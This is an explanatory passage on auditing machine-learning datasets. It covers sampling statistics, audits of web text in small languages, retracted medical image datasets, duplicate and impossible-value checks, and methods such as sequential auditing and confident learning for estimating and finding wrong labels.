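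The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from a clean sample. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that an operation with no complications so far still carries risk. If none of *n* patients had complications, and *n* is more than 30, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Similarly, finding no faults in 300 records suggests that fewer than about 1% of the dataset is faulty, because at any higher rate a clean sample of that size would occur less than 5% of the time. In the firm's set of 50,000 emails, 1% would be 500 faulty ones.

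When reviewers do find faults, they should report a range as well as a percentage. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026), a native speaker judged 25 random pages from a collection of Slovak web text. Two (8%) were defective, but with so few pages the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 25%.

For most purposes, 300 records is a sensible start. Reading them takes one person a day or two and will probably reveal any fault common enough to make the developer choose a different dataset.

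### Sampling each part separately

A single sample of the whole dataset can hide a fault that affects only one part of it. The Slovak part of FineWeb2, a large public set of web text, holds 26.5 million pages from 96 crawls between 2013 and 2024. Šuppa and colleagues found that 1.4 million of these pages, or 5.32%, came from a content farm, a network of sites full of machine-generated text. A random sample of 300 pages would contain about 16 of them, so a reader would probably notice the farm. But the farm was almost absent before 2022 and made up 38.7% of the crawl labelled 2023-06 (06 is the week, not the month), so the amount of spam in a developer's training data would depend on which crawls they used.

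The developer can find such concentrations by dividing the dataset by source, date or contributor and drawing a random sample from each part. Dividing by contributor is most useful when anyone could add records. If there are thousands of contributors, the developer can sample those who added the most records individually and put the rest into a few groups, such as accounts opened in the month before the release.

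Small samples can reveal only large differences between parts of a dataset. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset*, a 2025 paper from the HPLT project, is a good example of the method.

To choose crawls for its next release, the HPLT team drew 50 random documents from each of four groups of web crawls in each of 22 languages. The groups differed in age and in whether the pages came from Common Crawl or the Internet Archive. About 10% of the texts read unnaturally, but the rate in the newer Common Crawl group was roughly half that of the other three. However, finding no faults in the 50 documents from one group in one language would rule out only fault rates above about 6% (3/50).

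To estimate the fault rate for the whole dataset, the developer has to weight each part's fault rate by its share of the records. Suppose nine tenths of the firm's emails come from a source where 1% are faulty, and the rest from a source where 20% are. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, much lower than the 10.5% given by a simple average of the two rates.

Overall averages like this one helped hide serious faults in multilingual text for years. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to read samples from five popular web datasets, each divided into separate collections, or corpora, by language or language pair. The volunteers read about 100 random lines from each of 205 corpora. In 87 of the corpora, less than half of the sample was usable, and in 15 the sample contained no correct sentences.

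One of the five datasets, mC4, has text in 101 languages. A random sentence from it has more than a 63% chance of being in one of the eight largest languages, where quality is nearly perfect. In the audited languages, 93% of sentences were correct when languages were weighted by size, but only 72% when every language counted equally. Someone who needs Shona text couldn't tell from either average that much of the Shona corpus was in Kinyarwanda, a different language.

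### Deciding whether a record belongs

A record is relevant if it matches the dataset's description and resembles the cases the model will handle. If some of the "emails" in the firm's download were forum posts, they would not match the description. Even genuine emails would be a poor sample if they all dated from 2003, since both spam and office mail look different today.

In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) audited text in Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland, and found data that passes only the first half of this test. None of the 100 records they drew from a collection called CulturaX was in the wrong language, but 93 were boilerplate, nearly all of it from Wikipedia stubs that bots had written about towns and stations. A program meant to understand Lombard conversation would learn very little from that boilerplate.

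Reviewers need a written test, or each will apply a private idea of relevance. The firm's could have four questions, which reviewers answer with "yes", "no" or "can't tell":

1. Is this a complete email, with a subject and a body? A signature on its own fails.
2. Is most of the new text in a language our staff use? Ignore quoted replies.
3. Could it have arrived at a company address? Forum posts and text messages fail.
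4. Does its header give a date in the last five years? If there is no date, answer "can't tell".

Each question covers one thing and settles a likely borderline case in advance. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) uses a similar approach for a dataset of claims from Wikipedia. Its reviewers asked whether each claim was complete, whether its label followed the stated rule, and whether the program had copied the surrounding text correctly. They checked 540 records, balanced across languages and labels, and each language scored between 90% and 100%. That is reassuring, but each language had only about 30 records in the sample, so even a perfect score is compatible with a fault rate of nearly 10% in that language's full data.

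More categories usually mean more disagreement. Kreutzer and colleagues had people who didn't speak a language repeat some of the work of people who did. On one dataset of translations, the two groups chose the same code 66% of the time when there were six codes, and 79% when the only choice was between correct and incorrect. Volunteers disagreed about what counted as "boilerplate" or a "short" phrase. On a dataset without translations, agreement was 98% even with six codes, so people who don't speak the language can do some of this work very well.

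Two teams can apply the same published codes differently. Kreutzer and colleagues read about 100 English–Lombard sentence pairs from the WikiMatrix dataset and judged 12% usable. Signoroni and Rychlý later read about as many, using the same codes, and judged 25% usable. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 50 attempts, so the teams probably had different standards for what counted as usable.

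In the Slovak audit, the reviewer had already labelled 117 of 255 pages when Šuppa and colleagues clarified that a fluent page counts as junk if it exists only to place links or keywords. The reviewer looked over the earlier labels and kept them, but did not judge those pages again. One suspected farm of machine-translated pages had a defect rate of only 7%, and 12 of the 14 labels behind that figure apparently date from before the clarification. The low rate may mean that the pages are harmless or that the old rule was too lenient.

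It is better to test the rules before the real audit. Two reviewers can judge the same 50 records separately, compare their answers, and rewrite any question that caused disagreement. They should repeat this with 50 new records each time until they rarely disagree, and then start the audit from the beginning.

### What later audits of web text found

Much of the web text in small languages is still unusable five years after *Quality at a Glance* first appeared. The table gives some of the Lombard results, each from a sample of 100.

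| Collection | Size | Usable records in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB (with English translations) | 8.7 million pairs | 1% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1.6 million texts | 12% |
| Glot500 | 342,000 texts | 45% |
| CulturaX | 4,793 texts | 7% |
| OLDI Seed (with English translations) | 6,193 pairs | 99% |

Only the last of these is the work of human translators. If 1% of NLLB is usable, it still contains about 87,000 good pairs, many more than OLDI Seed, but they are hard to find. When Kreutzer and colleagues used software to filter out text in the wrong language, the median share of correct sentences in their worst corpora rose from 14% to 44%, but the filter also discarded more than three quarters of the good sentences.

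Accurate collections can also fail the second part of the relevance test. Both halves of FLORES+, a standard set of test translations, scored 100% in the Lombard audit, but only about 15% of the text uses eastern spellings, so a model could do well on it and still work poorly for people in Brescia or Bergamo.

Auditors have also begun to use AI. Šuppa and colleagues gave a language model tools to search and count the Slovak pages, and asked it to find systematic defects without telling it what to look for. In three runs, each costing less than $3, it flagged seven patterns, and the native speaker's labels supported six. The model also wrote a rule for each pattern, and a program could apply all seven to the whole collection in under a second.

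For comparison, the team showed the same model 300 pages at a time without any tools. It found the content farm in a plain random sample. It did best with the 300 pages on which the language-detection software had been least confident, where it found four defects that were later confirmed. That was more than in any run with tools, at less than half the cost. A developer could similarly read a second sample of records that look suspicious. The random sample is still necessary, because the share of faults in the second sample can't be used to estimate the share in the rest of the dataset.

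### The stroke and autism photographs

Some datasets are so bad that inspecting a few dozen records is enough to reject them. In May 2026 Retraction Watch described a Kaggle folder called "droopy", which supposedly contained photographs of 1,024 different stroke patients. Adrian Barnett, the statistician who also worked on the stroke and diabetes tables, found Sylvester Stallone in it twice. George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig also appeared more than once, often in the same picture. Other photographs showed children and infants. If one image in 20 had been of a celebrity, a random sample of 59 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one.

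Looking at the pictures could not have revealed every fault. Barnett and Alexander Gibson used reverse image search, which finds other web pages showing the same picture, and learned that many of the people had Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that can look like a stroke but has a different cause. A model trained on these pictures would learn to label Bell's palsy as a stroke, but a doctor would need it to tell the two apart. A paper in *Scientific Reports* had used the folder to train a model for detecting strokes early. The journal retracted the paper on 29 June 2026.

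Kaggle had removed the folder by July. Retraction Watch gives the deleted dataset's title as "Facial droop and facial paralysis image" and identifies it as the celebrity collection from its May report. It must be the "droopy" folder, because the other image dataset in the retracted paper had disappeared by May. The stroke table with 5,110 records is a different dataset.

Barnett had told Kaggle, without success, that the images were scientific nonsense. He then matched four of them to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*, and Kaggle acted after the journal complained about copyright. The dataset's page now shows only an error message, so anyone with an old copy can't learn from it what was wrong. At least two papers published in 2026 used the images.

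The autism photographs that Dominy discusses had a less visible problem. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, a retired engineer put the dataset on Kaggle in 2019. It has more than 2,900 pictures of children's faces, half labelled autistic and half not. The engineer had taken pictures from websites about autism, and nobody had confirmed a diagnosis for any child. A reviewer could inspect every picture without finding an obviously wrong label, because autism can't be diagnosed from a face.

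The two halves also came from different places. *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* (Becker's Behavioral Health) quotes the publisher's head of research integrity as saying that the comparison pictures came from across the internet. A model could therefore score well by learning how pictures on autism websites differ from the others in lighting, cropping or file quality, without learning anything about the children. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the classes with each other as well as judge each record.

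The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the dataset. Springer Nature had retracted 38 works by March 2026. Kaggle had removed the original by May 2022, but its creator moved the files to Google Drive, and two other users posted what seemed to be copies on Kaggle. Those copies disappeared only after The Transmitter's reporters asked about them. Developers who find a dataset like this can benefit from searching for its images, since a copy may have a new name and no link to the original's history.

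### Checks on every record

Programs can't judge relevance as well as a careful reader, but they can examine millions of records for faults that follow a simple rule.

**Duplicates.** Exact copies are the easiest to find, because identical records have identical hashes. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, ran this check on every Wikipedia except the English one. It removed almost 60% of the 33,819 articles in Yorùbá, many of which consisted of a single word meaning "reference".

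A common measure for finding near-duplicates is the Jaccard score, which divides the number of phrases that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. If two emails each contain 100 different three-word phrases and share 92, the score is 92/108, or about 0.85. Comparing every pair in a large dataset would take too long, so programs use a shortcut called MinHash, which turns each phrase into a number and keeps only the smallest number for each text. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard score, so repeating this with, say, 100 different ways of numbering the phrases gives a good estimate. The program then compares only texts that match on several of the numbers.

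Tatariya and colleagues report that this method, with a threshold of 0.85, flagged 28% of non-English articles. In Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, it removed 80% of 6.1 million articles, most of them written by bots. Typical near-duplicates describe different regions in the same sentences, with only the name, population and area changed. A developer who counted articles would greatly overestimate how much Cebuano text there was to learn from.

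Some duplicates are legitimate. Spammers send the same message to thousands of people, and two real patients can match on every column of a table with only a few columns. Thousands of repeats, as in the stroke and diabetes tables, are much harder to explain. A lack of duplicates also doesn't prove that people wrote the text. The 1.4 million pages from the Slovak content farm had almost no near-copies on average, and none of the pages reached the audit's threshold for heavy duplication.

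**Impossible values.** Before looking at the data, the developer writes down the possible range for each column, then runs a program that lists every value outside it. In a well-known diabetes dataset of 768 women of Pima heritage, some records show a blood pressure, blood sugar or body mass index of zero. These values are impossible in a living patient, so *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) treats them as missing and replaces them with the column's median. Zero is possible for the number of pregnancies, so each column needs its own range. The program can also compare columns, for instance to find records with a discharge date earlier than the admission date.

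An impossible value may be harmless. In the Slovak collection, 40% of pages have a language-confidence score above the supposed maximum of 1, but none exceeds 1.00001. The excess comes from the arithmetic, though it could break software that expects a probability. In the clinical study *Development and internal validation of an artificial intelligence-driven precision rehabilitation model*, researchers checked implausible values against the original medical records where they could. Someone who downloads a dataset can seldom do this, and can only ask the maintainer or mark the value as missing.

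**Too few missing values.** Real records usually have gaps. *Secure distributed multiple imputation enables missing data inference for private data proprietors* uses a stroke registry from the US state of Georgia with 68,287 patients. One of its 15 columns was blank for 54% of patients. In a sample of intensive-care records, the average missing rate was 57%. A table of thousands of patients with almost no blanks therefore looks suspicious, but it does not prove fabrication. The rehabilitation study had no more than 4.9% missing in any key column after its researchers excluded columns with too many gaps. A dataset's creator may have done the same or filled the gaps with estimates, and the documentation should say if so.

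Records that appear in both the training and test data inflate test scores, as with the merged medical scans, so the developer should check for duplicates between the two sets as well as within each one. All records from one person, such as repeated scans of a patient, should go into the same set, even if no two are alike.

Overlap between datasets can be hard to see from their names. According to Signoroni and Rychlý, the Lombard part of the xP3x collection is essentially FLORES+ with an English instruction added. The HPLT team acknowledges that its corpus may contain some of the test data used to evaluate it, but argues that rival corpora probably have the same problem. That is a fair defence of the corpora's ranking, but not of their scores.

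**Comparison with an independent dataset.** Some faults in a dataset show up only when it is compared with another. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) discusses a set of web corpora in which the Bosnian corpus was significantly larger than the Serbian one. Their relative sizes matched neither the number of speakers nor the corpus sizes in a separate collection. Speakers of the two languages understand each other easily, so software may well have labelled Serbian pages as Bosnian. Counting pages in the Bosnian corpus alone would not reveal such an error. The paper recommends that native speakers inspect the text.

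The second dataset has to be independent, since two copies of the same source will contain the same errors. For the spam filter, the best comparison is a few hundred emails from the firm's own inboxes. The firm can compare their length, language, dates and number of links with those of the downloaded emails. If a third of the firm's real spam contains a fake invoice and hardly any of the downloaded spam does, the filter will have few examples to learn from.

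## Checking whether the labels are correct

A record can belong in a dataset and still have the wrong label. To find out how often this happens, reviewers compare a sample of labels with the records themselves, and software can point them to the labels most likely to be wrong. (Even if every label were correct, the dataset could still contain clean-label poison, which needs other checks.)

### Writing criteria for each class

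Reviewers need a definition of each class before they can judge whether a label is wrong. Suppose a customer signed up for a shop's newsletter years ago and no longer reads it. One reviewer might call it spam because the customer doesn't want it, and another might call it legitimate because the customer agreed to receive it. Neither reviewer is wrong unless the firm has defined spam, for example as "bulk mail that the recipient never agreed to receive". An email rarely shows whether the recipient agreed, so the firm also has to tell reviewers what to do when they don't know.

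Many public datasets don't define their labels. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 classes, such as letter, memo and invoice. Researchers have used it since 2015 to test programs that sort documents. Its makers acknowledged that the classes were not perfectly distinct, but published no definitions. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, therefore had to write criteria before they could count errors.

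Larson and Leach began by reading 1,000 pages from each class to see what it contained. Some classes mixed different kinds of documents, such as "resume", which included business cards and biographies of executives. Other classes overlapped, with scanned cheques in both "budget" and "invoice". Cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages but only 3.8% of the invoices, so Larson and Leach ruled that cheques belong in "budget". For about two years, they revised the rules whenever a reviewer found a page that the rules didn't cover.

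This approach is fair to the original annotators because it follows the dataset's own labelling conventions, but a developer also has to check whether those conventions suit the product. For example, "budget" is a correct label for a cheque under RVL-CDIP's conventions, but it would be wrong for a company whose accounts department files cheques with invoices.

The criteria also have to cover records with no single right answer. Larson and Leach sorted the problems they found into four groups.

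| Finding | Meaning | Share of all pages |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A different class is correct | 3.84% |
| Unknown | None of the 16 classes fits | 5.17% |
| Mixed | The label fits, but so does another class | 1.49% |
| Unsure | The reviewers could not decide | 0.98% |

The reported error rate is about 10.5%, excluding the unsure pages. Counting only labels that could be replaced with a better one gives 3.8% for the same dataset, so an error rate means little unless the report defines what counts as an error.

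ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, has the same difficulty. Researchers usually test programs on 50,000 of its images, each with one of 1,000 labels, and two teams have relabelled all 50,000. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had people accept or reject labels that several models had proposed. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, revised the class definitions and had people mark the objects in each image. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and that 3.8% showed nothing from any class. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that the two sets of new labels agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images. After setting aside the images reviewers were unsure about, Guo put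 the error rate at 11.1% using Volkov and Kisel's labels and 15.7% using Beyer and Hénaff's.

Volkov and colleagues argue that nobody can finish labelling a dataset this large in one pass, because annotators discover problems with the definitions only as they work. A developer should therefore expect to revise the definitions, and should recheck earlier labels whenever a definition changes.

### Settling disagreements between reviewers

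Reviewers will disagree about some records even with good criteria, and how a project settles these cases affects its error rate. For RVL-CDIP, seven volunteer students answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each page. The project lead then checked every "no" and "unsure", but only a sample of the "yes" answers. This removes false alarms efficiently but is less good at catching errors that a student missed, so the true error rate may be somewhat higher than 10.5%. On a test of 1,500 pages from five classes, the reviewers' agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.74, which is usually considered substantial.

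Another method is to take a vote. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, showed each suspicious record to five paid workers and counted the label as an error if fewer than three supported it. They rejected 2,916 ImageNet labels. For 1,428 of these, a majority agreed on a replacement. For the rest, the workers saw both classes, saw neither, or reached no majority. A vote can therefore show that a label is doubtful without showing what it should be, and some unanimous corrections were also wrong.

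For a few hundred emails, the firm could have two people judge each one independently and a third decide where they disagree. The third person should write down the reason so that it becomes a rule for similar emails. Anything still unresolved should stay "unsure" and appear separately in the results.

Testing a reviewer on records whose correct labels are already known also helps, because it measures how many errors the reviewer misses. Guo had one person check photographs from ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult images, and the person judged 10% of the labels wrong. On test images with known answers, the same person missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and did not object to any correct ones. A reviewer who catches 10 of 14 errors will report only 10/14 of the true rate, so the corrected estimate is 10% ÷ (10/14) = 14%. The correction is rough because there were so few test images, and Guo gives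 a range of 7% to 25%.

### How many labels to check

The earlier rule for sample size gave the chance of seeing at least one faulty record. Estimating how many labels are wrong takes a larger sample. If *p* is the expected error rate and *m* is the margin the developer will accept on either side, the number of records to review is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning 95% of samples drawn this way would give a range that includes the true rate. For an expected error rate of 10% and a margin of 2 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02², or about 864. If the firm checks 864 random emails and finds 86 wrong labels, it can estimate that 8% to 12% of its 50,000 emails, or 4,000 to 6,000, are mislabelled.

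The size of the dataset has little effect on how many records need checking. For 50,000 emails, a formula that accounts for size gives about 850 instead of 864. The expected error rate has a much larger effect. The same margin requires about 456 records if 5% of labels are wrong and 1,537 if 20% are. A developer who doesn't know what rate to expect can check 100 records first to get a rough estimate. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of records needed.

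A single sample estimates the error rate of each class much less precisely than that of the whole dataset. If the firm split 864 reviews evenly among 16 classes, each class would get 54, and the margin of error for a class with 10% wrong labels would be about 8 percentage points. In RVL-CDIP, where the error rate ranges from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters, 54 reviews per class would be enough to identify the worst class but not to rank most of the others.

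The margin of error also covers only the random variation that comes from sampling. Before checking all 400,000 pages, Larson and another team had estimated the error rate from a sample of 16,000 training pages. The sample gave 9.8%, including mixed pages, and the full review found 10.45% for the same part of the dataset. This difference is small but larger than chance would normally produce. Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole class notice more borderline pages. For example, press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation", and the reviewers saw how they were divided only after reading many of both.

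### Stopping as soon as the estimate is good enough

The calculation assumes that the reviewer chooses the sample size in advance. In practice, people look at the results as they go and are tempted to stop when the results look good, so a lucky run of correct labels could make a poor dataset pass. Sequential auditing solves this by using ranges that remain valid however often the reviewer looks, which lets the reviewer stop as soon as the range is narrow enough.

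In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) tested a new sequential method on 33,403 labels of wildlife photographed by automatic cameras in Kenya. Experts had already corrected these labels, so the team could replay the audit 100 times, revealing the corrections in a different order each time. Their method needed a median of 603 reviews to estimate the error rate within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence, while an earlier sequential method, from 2020, needed 4,021.

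The program calculates the range by making imaginary bets. For every possible error rate, say 10%, it starts with one dollar and bets that the true rate is higher. If the true rate is 10%, the bets are fair, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $44 is at most 1 in 44. If the money reaches $44, the program rules out 10%. It also makes a second series of bets that the true rate is lower. Together, the two series wrongly rule out the true rate in at most 2 of 44 audits, or about 4.5%. The rates not yet ruled out form the current range. The reviewer can check the range as often as they like without raising the 4.5% limit, because it covers the money reaching $44 at any point.

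The method also chooses which label to review next. It groups the records by their given label and predicts the error rate *e* in each group from the reviews so far. It then gives each group a priority:

priority = records left to review × √(e(1 − e))

If two groups each have 1,000 records left, and their predicted error rates are 50% and 1%, their priorities are 500 and about 99, so the program picks from the more uncertain group about five times as often. A group where almost every label is wrong also gets a low priority, because another review there would tell the expert little. The program gives 30% of the weight to group size alone to guard against a bad early guess.

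Picking more often from error-prone groups would normally exaggerate the error rate, so the program corrects for it after each review:

new reading = predicted overall rate + [records left in the group / (all records × chance of picking the group)] × (result − e)

The result is 1 if the label was wrong and 0 if it was right. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels, and a group with 1,000 labels left to review has a 20% chance of being picked and a predicted error rate of 30%. The part in square brackets is 1,000 / (10,000 × 0.2) = 0.5. A wrong label adds 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to the predicted rate, and a correct one subtracts 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. On average, these changes cancel out if 30% of the group's labels are wrong, and move the estimate in the right direction if the prediction was off. Bad predictions therefore increase the number of reviews needed but don't bias the estimate.

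Lin and colleagues ran the same test on three other datasets with corrected labels: small photographs (CIFAR-10N), part of ImageNet, and words in news articles (CleanCoNLL). The table shows the number of reviews needed for a margin of 2 points.

| Dataset | New method | New method, records picked at random | Earlier sequential method | Ordinary fixed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife | 603 | 814 | 4,021 | 1,481 |
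| CIFAR-10N | 790 | 980 | 4,035 | 1,434 |
| ImageNet | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 | 748 |
| CleanCoNLL | 281 | 293 | 435 | 119 |

Most of the reduction in reviews for the Kenyan labels came from the better predictions and betting, which cut the number from 4,021 to 814. Choosing which records to review cut it by another quarter. On the last two datasets, an ordinary fixed sample needed fewer reviews than any sequential method shown. That comparison favors the fixed sample, because Lin and colleagues calculated its size from the true error rate, which a real reviewer wouldn't know. Still, a firm with two classes and no specialist software can reasonably check 864 emails and stop there.

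### Errors that matter more than others

Lin and colleagues had a practical reason for studying the Kenyan labels. Some conservation schemes pay landowners according to the variety of wildlife on their land, so a wrong label can change a payment. One common measure of variety is the Hill–Shannon diversity score, where *p* is each species' share of the records:

diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Two equally common species give a diversity score of 2, but if one makes up 90% of the records and the other 10%, the score is only 1.38. Mistakes in the original Kenyan labels inflated this score by 65%, from 4.94 to 8.16. An overall error rate would not have shown this, because the effect depends on which species people or software confused. Labelling cattle as lions can add a rare species to the list, while mixing up two common antelopes changes the score very little.

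The method can prioritize reviewing the labels that would change the score most. With this approach, it needed a median of 1,625 reviews to estimate the diversity score to within 5%, compared with 2,550 when labels were chosen at random. A version that relied on more assumptions needed only 250. Its range included the true score at the end of 96 of 100 runs, but at every point in only 71, so it suits a quick check better than a decision about money.

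The firm could use the same idea by weighting each kind of mistake according to its harm. If blocking a customer's order is ten times as harmful as letting through an advertisement, a legitimate email labelled "spam" would count as 1 and a spam email labelled "legitimate" as 0.1. Reviewers would then spend more of their time on emails labelled "spam".

### Confident learning, step by step

Checking a random sample gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong, but it finds only the errors in that sample. To find the rest, a developer needs software that flags suspicious labels. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used method, which is available in the free program cleanlab.

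The first step is to train a model on part of the data and have it predict the classes of records it has not seen. With five equal parts, the developer trains a model on four and uses it to predict the classes in the fifth, then repeats this until every record has a prediction. The records must be unseen because a model may memorise the labels of its training records, including the wrong ones. The table shows ten emails with made-up predictions.

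| Email | Given label | Predicted probability of spam | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spam | 0.95 | Spam |
| B | Spam | 0.90 | Spam |
| C | Spam | 0.85 | Spam |
| D | Spam | 0.60 | Not counted |
| E | Spam | 0.10 | Legitimate |
| F | Legitimate | 0.02 | Legitimate |
| G | Legitimate | 0.05 | Legitimate |
| H | Legitimate | 0.10 | Legitimate |
| I | Legitimate | 0.23 | Legitimate |
| J | Legitimate | 0.80 | Spam |

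Next, the program sets a threshold for each class by averaging the probabilities the model gives that class across the records labelled with it. For spam, this is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.68. For legitimate mail, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.77 and 0.20, which average 0.76. Separate thresholds help when a model tends to give lower probabilities for one class than another, perhaps because it was trained on fewer examples of that class.

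The program then assigns each email to a likely class if its probability reaches that class's threshold. If an email reaches more than one threshold, the program picks the most probable of those classes. Email E has a 0.90 probability of being legitimate, which is above the threshold of 0.76, so the program flags its "spam" label as a likely error. Email D reaches neither threshold, so the program leaves it out. The program then counts the remaining emails in a table that compares their given labels with their likely classes.

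| Given label | Likely spam | Likely legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 3 | 1 |
| Legitimate | 1 | 4 |

The table includes only four of the five emails labelled "spam", so the program scales that row up to five, giving 3.75 and 1.25. It then estimates that 1.25 + 1 = 2.25 of the ten labels are wrong, or 22.5%.

Finally, the program ranks the emails for review. One way is to score each email by taking the probability of its given label and subtracting the highest probability of any other class. Email E scores 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, J scores −0.60 and D scores 0.20, so a reviewer would look at E first, then J, and then D if there was time.

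In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues used this method on ten well-known test sets whose labels researchers had often assumed were correct. On average, the paid workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors. The team estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in each set were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for quick sketches. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels that the software had not flagged. For ImageNet the team found 5.8%, about half the rate Volkov and colleagues later reported, although the two studies defined errors differently.

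Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models tested. But on the mislabelled images, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat the wrong label. If the share of mislabelled ImageNet images had been 6 points higher, a small model would have outperformed a larger one on the corrected labels. A developer who compares models on badly labelled data could therefore choose the wrong model.

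### Why the method failed on RVL-CDIP

Confident learning works best when most labels in a class are right and the mistakes don't follow a pattern that a model can learn. If the annotators of the firm's emails marked nearly all 2,000 newsletters as spam, the model will confidently predict "spam" even for newsletters it wasn't trained on, and the program won't flag the wrong labels. If one careful annotator had labelled 20 newsletters "legitimate", the program would probably flag those 20 correct labels instead.

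RVL-CDIP has many errors of this kind. The reviewers found a better label for 3,878 pages in the "letter" class, and 84% of them were memos. Of the pages they corrected in the "invoice" class, 87% were budgets. The training and test data had the same pattern of errors, so a model could learn the wrong labels in training and be marked correct for repeating them on the test.

LayoutLLM, a published model, has a reported accuracy of 98.8%, so its predictions differed from only about 480 of the 40,000 test labels. The reviewers found problems with 4,317 of those labels, which means the predictions must have matched at least 3,837 (89%) of the problem labels. Some of these matches are harmless, because a "mixed" label is partly right, but the reported accuracy can't mean that the model sorts 98.8% of documents correctly.

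Larson and Leach tested confident learning with 11 models trained on the original labels. For this test, they counted the unsure pages as wrong, which made the true error rate in the test data 11.8%. Confident learning estimated the rate at 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. Of the pages it flagged, 40% to 57% had a wrong label (its precision), but it found only 10.5% to 22.8% of all the wrong labels (its recall). The most accurate model had the lowest recall, probably because it had learned the dataset's mistakes best.

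The share of labels that any method flags depends on both measures:

share flagged = true error rate × recall / precision

For the most accurate model, this gives 11.8% × 10.5 / 57.1 = 2.2%. The flagged share matches the true error rate only when recall and precision are equal, and a developer can't know whether they are without checking some labels by hand. Confident learning was therefore a poor way to decide whether the dataset was good enough, but it was still useful for finding errors, since a flagged page was about four times as likely as an average page to have a wrong label.

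The table shows how this worked out for seven of the 16 classes. The last column is the average for the 11 models.

| Class | Labels with errors | Test pages with a near-copy in the training data | Wrong labels that confident learning found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 31.3% | 11.9% | 12.3% |
| Budget | 17.4% | 59.0% | 14.9% |
| Invoice | 14.9% | 68.8% | 16.6% |
| Email | 9.5% | 7.0% | 5.1% |
| Memo | 6.0% | 18.3% | 21.5% |
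| Specification | 3.4% | 82.2% | 36.0% |
| Resume | 1.5% | 57.6% | 32.0% |

Apart from email, the method did worst in the classes with the most errors, which are the ones where a developer most needs help.

A separate fault is that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. Larson and Leach looked for repeated scans of one page and for forms with the same layout but different entries. A program found the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then compared the details of the images and the text. In a check against 1,472 pairs that people had judged, every match it reported was genuine, but it missed about one in six real matches, so the true share is probably higher. The proportion was almost the same (35.4%) in another part of the dataset that the makers had set aside, which suggests that the copies were there before anyone divided the pages,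 so dividing them again at random would not help.

Near-copies inflate accuracy scores, but they can't fully explain why models repeat wrong labels. Across the 16 classes, the share of errors is almost unrelated to the share of copies. Letters, for example, have by far the most errors but relatively few copies.

Models could also use the pages' identification numbers as a shortcut to the right class. Lawyers stamped these numbers on about 92% of the pages during the lawsuits. Pages with nearby numbers often belong to the same class, perhaps because companies kept similar documents together. Almost all the numbers on handwritten pages begin with 5. Larson and Leach trained a program using only details of the numbers, such as their digits and position, and it chose the right class 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. When they erased the numbers, a leading model lost 11 points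 of accuracy.

A model that agrees with the labels on new pages may therefore have learned only how lawyers numbered the files, which makes its agreement weaker evidence that the labels are correct. Testing the model on old invoices with the same stamps would not reveal this problem, but testing it on invoices from the developer's own company would.

The full review took seven students about two years, and few developers could commit that much labor. For an earlier study, nine people had searched the same dataset for personal information and marked it on 15,956 pages. The marked information included 2,342 US Social Security numbers. Larson and Leach have released corrected labels and a version of the pages with the personal details replaced, so anyone who still needs RVL-CDIP should use that version.

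### Images that every model gets wrong

A model's errors are a good way to find wrong labels, provided the model has not learned those labels. Guo ran 66 publicly available image classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. All 66 disagreed with the given label on 1,892 images. Of those that reviewers had been able to decide on, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model could recognise, which is what researchers usually hope to find.

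Developers can use such a list to choose records for review, but it trades one kind of success for another. The share of all wrong labels on the list is:

share found = share of records on the list × error rate on the list / overall error rate

Reviewing the images flagged by the 66 classifiers would be efficient but would find only about 21% of the wrong labels (3.8% × 61% / 11.1%). A single, older classifier disagreed with the labels on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those labels were wrong. Reviewing this longer list would find about 63% of the errors.

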